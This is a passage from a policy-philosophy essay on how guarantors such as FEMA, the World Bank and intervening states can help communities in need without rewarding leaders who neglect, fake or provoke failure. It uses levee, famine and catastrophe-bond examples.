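Rawls treats each society as if it were one person deciding how much to save. In *Critical Notice* (2001), a review of Rawls's book, Kok-Chor Tan objects that many citizens have no say in their government's policies, and others inherit policies that began before they were born. Following the philosopher Charles Beitz, Tan compares these citizens to the children of imprudent parents. People don't generally think such children have a weaker claim to help because their parents chose badly.

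The objection is stronger when neglect takes years to cause harm. If a town voted to stop maintaining its levees 15 years before a flood, and the voting age is 18, nobody under 33 at the time of the flood could have voted on it. Some older residents will have voted against it, and others will have moved in since.

Some philosophers who hold nations responsible for their choices also believe that everyone is owed a minimum. In *National responsibility and global justice*, Miller (2008) defends national responsibility, though he recognises that it depends on who controls the government and on outside constraints. He also requires the protection of basic human rights everywhere. Sahar Akhtar (2009), reviewing Miller's book of the same name, describes how someone looking at a picture of a starving person may see a victim and then wonder what that person could have done differently. When leaders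 have gamed a guarantee, the starving person is probably not the one who could have acted differently.

Tan regards waste as a practical problem in delivering what justice requires, not as a reason to owe people less. This is convincing if a badly run ministry loses some of the money. It is less convincing if the money gives a ruler a reason to cause another famine, because the guarantor would then be harming some of the people it has a duty to.

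### Abandoning people who were careless

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that justice does not allow others to abandon even people who need rescue because of their own bad choices. She criticizes luck egalitarianism, the view that society should compensate people for bad luck but not for the foreseeable results of their own choices. She imagines an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. Under the strictest version of the view, an ambulance crew could justly leave the driver to die.

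Anderson thinks it would be unjust to end the driver's treatment even if a court had already found the driver at fault while the driver was still on a respirator. She uses this case to address the reply that crews should rescue everyone and settle questions of fault later. A guarantor is in a similar position when it has proof that a community neglected its defences but the community still needs help.

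In Anderson's view, society guarantees people certain goods, including medical care, but leaves them to bear many other losses. If the driver's son died in the crash, nobody would have to compensate the driver, although that loss may be worse than going without surgery on an injured leg. A guarantor could follow the same principle by promising evacuation, food and protection from violence, but not new houses or the repayment of a city's debts. It would then abandon nobody, and leaders would have less to gain by gaming the guarantee.

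Anderson's argument is about what citizens of a democratic state owe one another, so it applies more readily to India's central government than to a foreign guarantor. She mentions that the Red Cross helps all victims of war, including aggressors, but as an example of compassion, which she distinguishes from equality. Defending luck egalitarians, Carl Knight replies that some of her arguments do not address positions they hold. Anderson herself reports that most luck egalitarians would add compulsory insurance or similar measures to protect careless people.

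Limiting help to the blameless could also encourage a new kind of gaming. Notes from Pomona College's course *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) summarise the argument in Anderson's article that such a rule would encourage people to attribute their misfortunes to bad luck. For example, a mayor who had neglected the levees would have a reason to call the rain unprecedented. One participant wondered whether Anderson's concern with oppression would similarly encourage people to claim to be oppressed.

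### A town that chose neglect unanimously

Suppose every adult in a town votes to stop maintaining the levees and cut taxes instead, because the guarantor has promised to rebuild after any flood. They all understand the risk. Unlike Rawls's pastoral society, they intend other people to pay for their choice.

These adults have the weakest claim of anyone considered so far. They would have little ground for complaint if the guarantor rescued them by boat and then refused to rebuild their houses, or rebuilt them and sent a bill. But the town also has children, who did not vote, and on Anderson's view even the adults should not be left to drown because they were selfish. Refusing help comes closer here than in the earlier cases to penalising only the people responsible, since most of those who would suffer made the decision. Even so, the guarantor can rescue everyone and recover its money afterwards.

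### A dictator who starves a province to attract aid

The people of a starving province have not forfeited anything. There is still a serious argument for refusing to help, because a dictator who profits from a famine may cause another. Suppose he takes 30 per cent of any food that passes through his government, and the guarantor could deliver food itself but would lose half its value to extra transport and security costs.

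| Guarantor's response | Dictator's gain | Value of food reaching the province |
|---|---|---|
| Send food worth 100 through the government | 30 | 70 |
| Send nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Spend 100 on delivering food directly | 0 | 50 |
| Deliver food directly and seize 20 of the dictator's foreign assets | −20 | 50 |

Sending nothing and delivering the food directly both deny the dictator a reward, so they should discourage him about equally from causing another famine, but only direct delivery feeds people. Seizing his assets discourages him more than sending nothing would, without harming the province. In practice, he may still benefit from direct delivery because he no longer has to feed the province himself. He may also attack the convoys.

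If food can only go through the government, sending it may help cause the next famine, but withholding it would let people starve now for the sake of a famine that might be prevented. The same people may be the victims both times, so the guarantor cannot dismiss the second famine as somebody else's doing. It has to estimate how likely the dictator is to repeat the tactic and whether, by then, the guarantor could deliver food without the government.

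### A small faction that provokes a massacre

Suppose that 500 fighters attack the police in a province of one million people, hoping that the army will massacre civilians and that foreign troops will then intervene. If the guarantor stays away because "the province" provoked the army, almost everyone it leaves unprotected had no say in the attack. Kuperman proposes withholding intervention from rebels unless the state's response is grossly disproportionate. His proposal has the same problem, because the army may still kill villagers without reaching that threshold.

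Helping the people without rewarding those who gamed the guarantee is harder here than in the famine. The dictator wanted food or money, which the guarantor could send by another route. The fighters want someone to stop the army, which is also what would save the villagers. The guarantor could protect the villages but refuse to recognise the faction's government or let its leaders profit from the rescue. That would reduce the reward for provocation, but a faction about to lose the war would still gain from a ceasefire.

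## Rules that make failure less worth faking, allowing or causing

A guarantor that protects people even when their leaders have gamed the guarantee needs another way to discourage those leaders. It can make failure worse for them or make its intervention less useful to them. Most of the practical experience with this comes from disaster relief and banking, and much less comes from war or constitutional breakdown.

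### Leaving part of the loss with the community

In the levee example, the town maintained its levees as long as it bore more than a quarter of any flood loss. A guarantor can make the town bear part of the loss in two ways. Under a 25% share, the town pays 25 of a loss of 100, or 15 of a loss of 60. Under a deductible, it pays the first 25 of any loss and the guarantor pays the rest. Both arrangements give the town a reason to prevent floods, but only the percentage share gives it a reason to limit the damage from a bad one. If a second wall would cut the damage from 100 to 60, building it would save the town 10 in each flood under the percentage share and nothing under the deductible.

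A deductible is still harder to game than the simple threshold the United States uses. After a disaster, a governor can ask for Public Assistance, which is federal money for clearing debris and rebuilding public facilities. In the 2025 financial year, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) generally recommended this help if the damage exceeded $1.89 per state resident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Will Disaster-Stricken Communities Receive FEMA Aid?* (2025). For a state of 10 million people, that is $18.9 million. Suppose the federal government pays 75 per cent of all costs once damage exceeds the threshold. A state with $18 million of damage then gets nothing and a state with $19 million gets $14.25 million, so officials just below the threshold have a strong reason to find another million. With a deductible of $18.9 million, damage of $19 million would bring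 only $75,000.

FEMA proposed a deductible in 2016 and 2017, partly because of concerns that the existing process, as FEMA put it, "inadequately assesses State capacity". The amounts ranged from nearly $53 million for California to $1 million for Alaska, Vermont and Wyoming, County News reported, and states could reduce them by taking precautions such as stricter building codes in flood-prone areas. FEMA withdrew the plan after states and others objected, so nobody knows whether it would have made states prepare better.

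Sharing the cost discourages neglect. It also discourages feigned inability, because a false claim saves the government less. But a finance ministry can then falsely claim that it cannot pay its share. If the guarantor waives the share for poor communities, it protects people who cannot pay but gives other governments a reason to look poor. Cost sharing does little to deter a faction that provokes a massacre, because villagers bear most of the loss.

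### Paying more to communities that prepared

A guarantor can reward preparation and still help those who did not prepare. Suppose it covers 80 per cent of flood losses for a town that maintained its levees and 75 per cent for a town that did not. Upkeep costs 10, and expected losses are 10 with maintenance and 50 without. A town that maintains its levees pays 12 on average, 10 for upkeep and 2 for its share of the losses, while a town that neglects them pays 12.5. The town therefore maintains its levees, and the guarantor pays 8 on average. If the guarantor covered 80 per cent regardless, a neglectful town would pay only 10, so the town would stop maintaining its levees and the guarantor would pay 40.

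A penalty this small is easier to enforce than a refusal to help, because even a neglectful town gets most of its losses back. But it works only if the town's leaders count all of its losses. To deter the mayor who counts only 40 per cent of them, the guarantor would have to cut the neglectful town's cover below 46 per cent, and the residents would then pay for more than half of the flood damage because their mayor was short-sighted.

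The guarantor also has to inspect the levees before the flood, and officials may prepare for the inspection instead of the flood, for example by writing an emergency plan that nobody rehearses. Kuperman points out that such conditions in insurance also lose their force once a loss has begun, because the payment no longer depends on what the insured party does. The International Monetary Fund instead attaches conditions to a rescue already under way. A government desperate for money will then promise a great deal, but may break its promises later if it knows the Fund wants to avoid a default.

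The United States has tried to reward states for preparing for disasters, with little result so far. A 2018 law directed FEMA to offer a higher share of recovery money to states that had already invested in reducing disaster damage, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Recommends Improvements to FEMA Policy to Help States Reduce Disaster Risk* (2025). FEMA did not publish an interim policy until late 2024. By April 2025, its officials had told staff to rescind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA Freezes Disaster Resilience Policy as Agency Narrows Work* (2025).

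In May 2026 a council that President Donald Trump had set up to review FEMA revived the idea. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026) lists a sliding cost share among the council's recommendations and notes that many of the changes to disaster grants would probably need legislation. The federal government now pays between 75 and 100 per cent. Under the proposal, ICMA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Final Report* explains, it would pay between 50 and 75 per cent, depending on how each state performed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly* warns that states with little money or few past disasters could lose support when they most need it. To avoid this, FEMA would have to compare each state's effort with its means, which would again require deciding whether a badly prepared state was unable or unwilling to prepare.

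### Paying for the storm instead of the damage

Parametric insurance pays a set amount when a measurement such as wind speed or rainfall passes a threshold the parties agreed on in advance. Nobody has to assess the damage or determine whose fault it was.

Suppose the guarantor pays the town 80 whenever the river rises above a certain mark, which happens half the time. When it does, the town always floods without upkeep and floods one time in five with it. The payment averages 40 whether or not the town maintains its levees, so the town keeps the whole saving of 40 from upkeep and has a full incentive to pay for it. But the guarantor also pays when the river crosses the mark and the town stays dry, as a well-maintained town does four times out of five. For such a town, the guarantor pays an average of 40, compared with 8 under the scheme that rewards preparation.

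Jamaica has bought this kind of cover through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a storm meets the agreed conditions. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes a grid of 19 boxes over the island and the surrounding sea. Each box has its own threshold for air pressure at the centre of a storm, and lower pressure brings a larger payout. After Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, a separate company calculated whether the storm had met the terms of an earlier bond, and the World Bank (2025) announced a full payout of $150 million. Confirmation came nine days after landfall. The government had no way to lower the air pressure, and it would have received the same amount if it had spent the previous year strengthening roofs.

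In 2024, however, the bond had paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl because the air pressure was not low enough, even though the prime minister had declared the island a disaster area (Insurance Journal, 2025). Jamaica had other insurance and credit for less extreme storms. Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection thought these gave it enough money, according to Artemis' *Jamaica's disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*. The cover is also expensive. The $200 million bond that replaced the old one in May 2026 has a risk margin of 6.75 per cent a year, or $13.5 million, while the expected payout is about $5 million a year.

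Malawi fared much worse. For the 2015–16 farming season, it paid $4.7 million for drought cover from African Risk Capacity, an insurance body linked to the African Union. The policy would pay if a model based on satellite rainfall data estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017) reports that the model's estimate was 20,594, while the government, working with UN agencies and charities, found 6.5 million people in need of food. Reeves wrote for ActionAid, a charity that opposes reliance on such insurance, but the insurer later revised its result. After the government objected, the insurer found that farmers had switched from the type of crop assumed in the model, according to Artemis' *African Risk Capacity in $8m parametric insurance payout to Malawi*.

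African Risk Capacity (2016) announced a payout of about $8.1 million that November. The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after Malawi had declared an emergency, and the whole drought response cost an estimated $395 million. The correction was justified, but it also means that a government could dispute an automatic trigger and get the result changed. An earlier Malawian scheme never paid because it used average rainfall across the whole country, so rain in one region always cancelled out drought in another.

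The best results come from Mexico, where a disaster fund called Fonden released money to municipalities when rainfall passed a threshold. *Rules for Recovery* (del Valle, de Janvry and Sadoulet, 2020) used that rule to estimate the fund's effect and found that eligible municipalities were 6 per cent brighter at night than ineligible ones for a year after a disaster, a sign of faster economic recovery. The rules also protected the money from political abuse. *Saving Lives with Indexed Disaster Funds* estimates that access to the fund prevented about 75 per cent of the extra deaths that follow a disaster, with the largest effects where health services had been weak. However, the strict cut-off denied benefits of this size to municipalities with slightly too little rain.

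The council that reviewed FEMA wants to replace Public Assistance with parametric grants. In E&E News's *Internal report urges Trump to transform disaster aid*, the insurance expert Carolyn Kousky says these grants would be faster and more flexible for states. But the Federation of American Scientists objects that the council's example uses hurricane categories, which measure only wind. Water caused much of the damage from Hurricanes Ike in 2008 and Harvey in 2017.

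Parametric triggers prevent gaming only if nobody with an interest in the payment can influence the measurement. Air pressure meets this condition, but a count of dead civilians doesn't, because an armed group can raise it by provoking retaliation. If foreign troops came automatically after 1,000 deaths, a group like the Kosovo Liberation Army would know exactly how much retaliation it had to provoke. A guarantor could perhaps use such triggers for drought or earthquakes, but it has no similarly independent measure of how well a country's courts work.

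### Keeping rescue uncertain

Central banks often refuse to say in advance which failing banks they will rescue, because a bank that might be left to fail will be more careful. They call this constructive or creative ambiguity. *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity* (Freixas, 1999) offers a justification for it. In the model, a rescue avoids the social cost of a bankruptcy, but the prospect of rescue subsidizes the bank by letting it borrow more cheaply. If the central bank can commit to a policy in advance, its best policy toward many banks is to rescue a random selection of those that qualify and let the others fail. Whether a bank qualifies depends on how much uninsured debt it has.

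In the levee example, suppose the guarantor covers all of a town's losses, but only with probability q. Upkeep then saves the town 40(1 − q), which is more than its cost of 10 if q is below 75 per cent. A one-in-four chance of refusal therefore has the same effect on upkeep as making every town pay a quarter of its losses. But cost sharing leaves each of four flooded towns with a loss of 25, while random refusal leaves one with a loss of 100 and the other three with none. Such uneven losses may be tolerable for bank shareholders, but they are hard to defend to people whose homes have flooded.

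The guarantor also has to be able to follow through on a refusal. Freixas finds that when the guarantor cannot commit to a policy in advance, banks arrange their finances to get the most from the rescue they foresee. If a bank's collapse would do enough damage, the best policy is always to rescue it, so ambiguity protects the guarantor least from the parties that can do the most harm. Freixas cites a survey of 104 failing banks around the world, of which the authorities rescued 73 and closed 31. A later model, *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity*, likewise treats a promise never to rescue as too costly to be credible. It finds that random rescue can lead a bank to hold more capital than the minimum, unless capital is too expensive.

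Kuperman sees little use in adding uncertainty to humanitarian intervention because there is already plenty. Decisive intervention came in Kosovo after about 2,000 deaths, but in Bosnia only after about fifty times as many. More uncertainty could also help a biased guarantor, which could refuse to help its opponents and claim that the refusal was random. A public lottery would prevent that, but it is hard to imagine a government using one to decide whether to respond to a famine.

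### Help that rebuilds capacity and then ends

The International Criminal Court's version of this remedy is positive complementarity, which means helping states investigate and try international crimes themselves. Hobbs (2020), in *The Catalysing Effect of the Rome Statute in Africa*, considers Colombia the typical success because the court helped it pursue crimes committed there over several decades.

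Hobbs contrasts this with Gabon, which referred itself to the court in September 2016. Violence had followed a disputed presidential election, and the government accused the opposition leader, Jean Ping, of inciting genocide. Ping sent the prosecutor evidence against government officials. In 2018 the prosecutor closed the matter because the alleged crimes were not of a kind the court can try. Hobbs asks why the court had not worked with Gabon as it had with Colombia, and argues that such support should begin as soon as a state joins. The court's statute does not oblige members to write the crimes it covers into their own law, so a state may not discover that it is unprepared until after a massacre.

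Early support also makes it harder for a government to feign inability, because if the court has spent five years training a country's judges, it will know roughly what they can do. But training cannot make a government want fair trials. Gabon's referral suggests that its government wanted its opponents prosecuted, and better-equipped courts might have helped it do that at home. Colombia already had a working court system and experienced judges, so its success is weak evidence about countries that have neither.

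If the help stops when the country becomes capable, the government loses money by improving and may do so slowly. A fixed end date avoids this, but the help may run out while the courts are still weak. The guarantor could instead pay all the new judges' salaries in the first year and 20 percentage points less each year after that, whatever progress the country made. A government that prepared early would then gain nothing by hiding it. If the courts were not ready after five years, the guarantor could take individual cases without resuming the payments. These measures would not help with a ruler who keeps the courts weak on purpose.

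### Denying factions what they wanted

Kuperman asked which of insurers' standard remedies could discourage rebels from provoking a massacre. A deductible would mean intervening only after the violence passed some level. Many rebel leaders would accept that, and in practice foreigners already wait. Partial cover would mean always sending too little help for the rebels to win. Outsiders more or less did this in Bosnia from 1992 to 1995, with humanitarian aid and very limited air strikes. The Muslim side kept fighting, hoping outsiders would do more, and eventually they did.

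The reforms that Kuperman recommends have four parts:

- Outsiders should not intervene on behalf of rebels unless the state's retaliation is grossly disproportionate.
- They should deliver food, shelter and medical care in ways that help rebels as little as possible, through narrow corridors and policed camps instead of large safe areas.
- They should spend heavily on persuading states to meet the legitimate demands of peaceful groups.
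- They should not force a government to give up power or territory without first sending troops to protect civilians from a backlash.

Supporting peaceful groups is the most attractive part, because it rewards people for avoiding violence and leaves nobody unprotected. Western governments did the reverse in Kosovo, and later spent billions of dollars on the war and reconstruction. But politicians find it hard to win support for this kind of spending, because there are no pictures of a massacre that was prevented.

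Critics can fairly object that the first part leaves civilians exposed. A state that knows foreigners will intervene only if its retaliation is grossly disproportionate may treat any lesser violence as permitted. Kuperman acknowledges that limits on intervention may make states more willing to use violence. Suppose that rebellion has a 20 per cent chance of breaking out, that the state answers half of all rebellions with mass killing, and that each mass killing takes 30,000 lives. The expected toll is 3,000. If the rule cuts the chance of rebellion to 12 per cent but the state now responds with mass killing 80 per cent of the time, the expected toll is still 2,880, so the rule saves few lives if states take it as permission.

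Kuperman argues that the reforms could only have improved matters in Darfur, since the worst outcome they allowed was what actually happened. This assumes that Sudan would not have killed more people, or killed them sooner, after hearing that nobody would help the rebels at first. It also assumes that somebody could quickly judge whether the retaliation was disproportionate. Kuperman names the UN Security Council as the obvious judge but concedes that politics and vetoes could interfere.

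When a faction brings down a government peacefully, the guarantor may not need to judge anyone's motives. If Cuba's constitution had let whoever attended choose a president after one failed session, the Moderates' walkout in 1906 would have let the Liberals choose. The guarantor could also bar boycotting parties from posts in its administration. In Cuba the Americans let many Moderates keep their jobs, which made American rule more attractive to the party that had brought it about. But such a ban would also punish a party that stayed away because gunmen were waiting outside.

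### Limits on the guarantor

Rules can reduce what a guarantor gains from producing a failure, raise the penalty it expects, or take away its power to declare that a failure has happened.

Under Jamaica's bond, an outside company checks the storm, so whoever pays does not also declare the failure. An independent court could play the same role for a political guarantee. This would stop a guarantor from inventing a failure, as India's central government did after national elections. It would not stop a guarantor from causing real riots and then citing them as the failure, unless the judges could also consider who was responsible. Courts are also slow, so a reasonable compromise would let the guarantor send police or food at once, but not dismiss a minister or dissolve a parliament until the court had ruled.

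For armed intervention, the Security Council is supposed to decide before states act. *Authorising humanitarian intervention* defends such procedures, arguing that they reduce mistakes about whether there is a just cause and make it harder to use humanitarian motives as a pretext. Kuperman is less confident, because permanent members could use their vetoes to protect allies, who would then have less to fear from killing civilians. States may also ignore the council. In 1999 the United States expected Russia and China to block action over Kosovo, so it acted through NATO.

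Kuperman also describes an arrangement in which the parties that might need protection decide who gets it. Some American banks in the early nineteenth century insured one another's deposits and watched one another closely, and they failed less often than banks under conventional deposit insurance. Kuperman thinks countries would never let vulnerable groups make such decisions about intervention. The arrangement is more realistic in a federation. Article 37 of Germany's present constitution lets the federal government compel a state to carry out its duties only with the consent of the Bundesrat, where the state governments vote. A state government that approves a false charge against another state has to consider that it could be accused next. For the same reason, state governments may protect a state that really has failed.

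Barring the guarantor from gaining by intervention weakens its motive to produce a failure. The treaty with Cuba could have forbidden the United States to acquire land there while it governed the island, and India's constitution could forbid permanent changes to a state under central rule. In the earlier example with the light penalty, all three ways of producing a failure were worthwhile because control was worth 50. If rules cut that value to 8, only withholding help, which lost the guarantor 6 on average, would still be worthwhile. A complete ban on gains is impossible, because the guarantor will usually prefer some local parties to others and can help them while it governs. And if intervention brings only expense, a guarantor with a right but no duty to intervene may not do so when people need it. Repaying its documented costs would reduce that problem if someone else checked the accounts.

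An expiry date limits how long a guarantor can benefit from control and forces it to justify staying. India's Article 356 has one, while the treaty with Cuba did not. But a determined guarantor can do a lot before then. India's central government ended the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir less than eight months after President's Rule began. A faction can also wait for the guarantor to leave, and the guarantor may have to leave before it has finished. In Manipur, violence returned within months of the end of central rule, though it is unclear whether a longer stay would have prevented it.

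An inquiry after the emergency can examine questions that nobody has time for during it, such as whether police reinforcements could have come sooner. Of these rules, only this one deals with a guarantor that deliberately held back. The inquiry needs access to the guarantor's records and the power to impose a penalty greater than the loss of what the guarantor took. The Bommai judgment came five years after the takeover of Karnataka and penalised nobody. Harsh penalties may make officials hesitate to intervene in a real collapse because they expect investigators to second-guess them. To limit this risk, the inquiry could penalise false statements and concealed evidence but not honest mistakes.

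### Strict triggers and loose ones

Any trigger based on imperfect evidence will sometimes leave people in real need without help and sometimes bring in a guarantor that nobody needed. Making the trigger stricter reduces unnecessary interventions but increases wrongful refusals. In the table below, which uses invented figures, 100 communities say their institutions have failed, and 60 are right. The last two columns score the harm, counting the worse mistake as 10 and the other as 1.

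| Trigger | In need but refused | Not in need but the guarantor comes | Harm if refusal is the worse mistake | Harm if needless intervention is the worse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3 | 30 | 60 | 303 |
| Moderate | 12 | 12 | 132 | 132 |
| Strict | 30 | 2 | 302 | 50 |

When the help is ambulances or food, wrongly refusing it is usually worse than sending it needlessly, so a loose trigger is best. This holds even if the loose trigger attracts enough false claims to double the needless interventions to 60, because the score rises only to 90. When the intervention would remove an elected government, acting needlessly may well be worse than wrongly refusing to act, so the trigger should be strict. A guarantor can therefore set different triggers for different kinds of help, except when the help itself involves a loss of self-government, as when only an occupying army can stop a massacre.

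Better audits would reduce both mistakes. Rules that make gaming less rewarding reduce the number of false claims, so the guarantor can treat the remaining claims more generously.

In the United States, the review council wants to raise FEMA's damage thresholds to account for inflation. The American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change* reports that, by the council's own analysis, 29 per cent of the disasters that presidents declared between 2012 and 2025 would then not have qualified. That is about 16 disasters and $113 million a year, or roughly $7 million per disaster. An internal FEMA memo of April 2025 had proposed a much larger increase of 400 per cent. According to the Congressional Research Service, 53 of 76 disasters from 2024 would have missed that threshold, but it expected only modest savings because most of the money goes to a few catastrophes.

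The savings are a poor reason to exclude so many disasters. FEMA's acting head, Cameron Hamilton, gave Congress a better one, that low thresholds discourage states from preparing and buying insurance. His argument is plausible and fits the levee example, but these figures do not show how much more states would prepare if the thresholds rose. Critics of an earlier plan to raise them said that states already managed most incidents without federal help.

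### Penalties and the people who pay them

A fine on a government that neglected its duties comes out of the budget for the schools and clinics that the guarantee is supposed to protect, and suspending aid has the same effect. The leaders who decided to neglect those duties may lose nothing. If the government has already collapsed, it may not be able to pay a fine at all.

Penalties on office-holders avoid this. The guarantor can remove a minister, ban the minister from office for ten years or seize money abroad, while the clinics stay open. The German banking study, in which action against managers worked best, supports this approach. Someone still has to establish who was responsible, which can be difficult if the neglect lasted through four governments.

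Leaders who face personal penalties also have a reason to conceal a real failure. Suppose a health minister finds that the ambulance service has collapsed. If the minister reports it, the guarantor will intervene and the minister will lose a job worth 10. If the minister hides it, there is a 40 per cent chance of discovery, which carries a penalty of 15. The expected loss from hiding the collapse is therefore 6, less than the 10 lost by reporting it, so the minister stays silent and patients go without ambulances. The guarantor would have to raise the chance of discovery above two-thirds to make reporting the better choice.

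It could instead reduce the penalty for leaders who report promptly. If the penalty after an early report were only 5, the minister would lose less by reporting the failure than by concealing it. But a minister deciding whether to maintain the service would also know that the penalty for neglect had fallen from 10 to 5. Kuperman's presentation of the reforms goes further and proposes ["golden parachutes"] for oppressive rulers who step down. A ruler offered a safe and comfortable exit may leave before starting a war, though other rulers may learn that oppression can earn them the same offer.

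Allowing other people to report a failure would make concealment harder without softening the penalty. If doctors, judges or a few thousand residents could request an inspection, the minister could no longer keep the guarantor away by saying nothing. A faction that wanted the guarantor to come would use the same right, but it would get only an inspection, and the inspectors could leave if they found the ambulances running.
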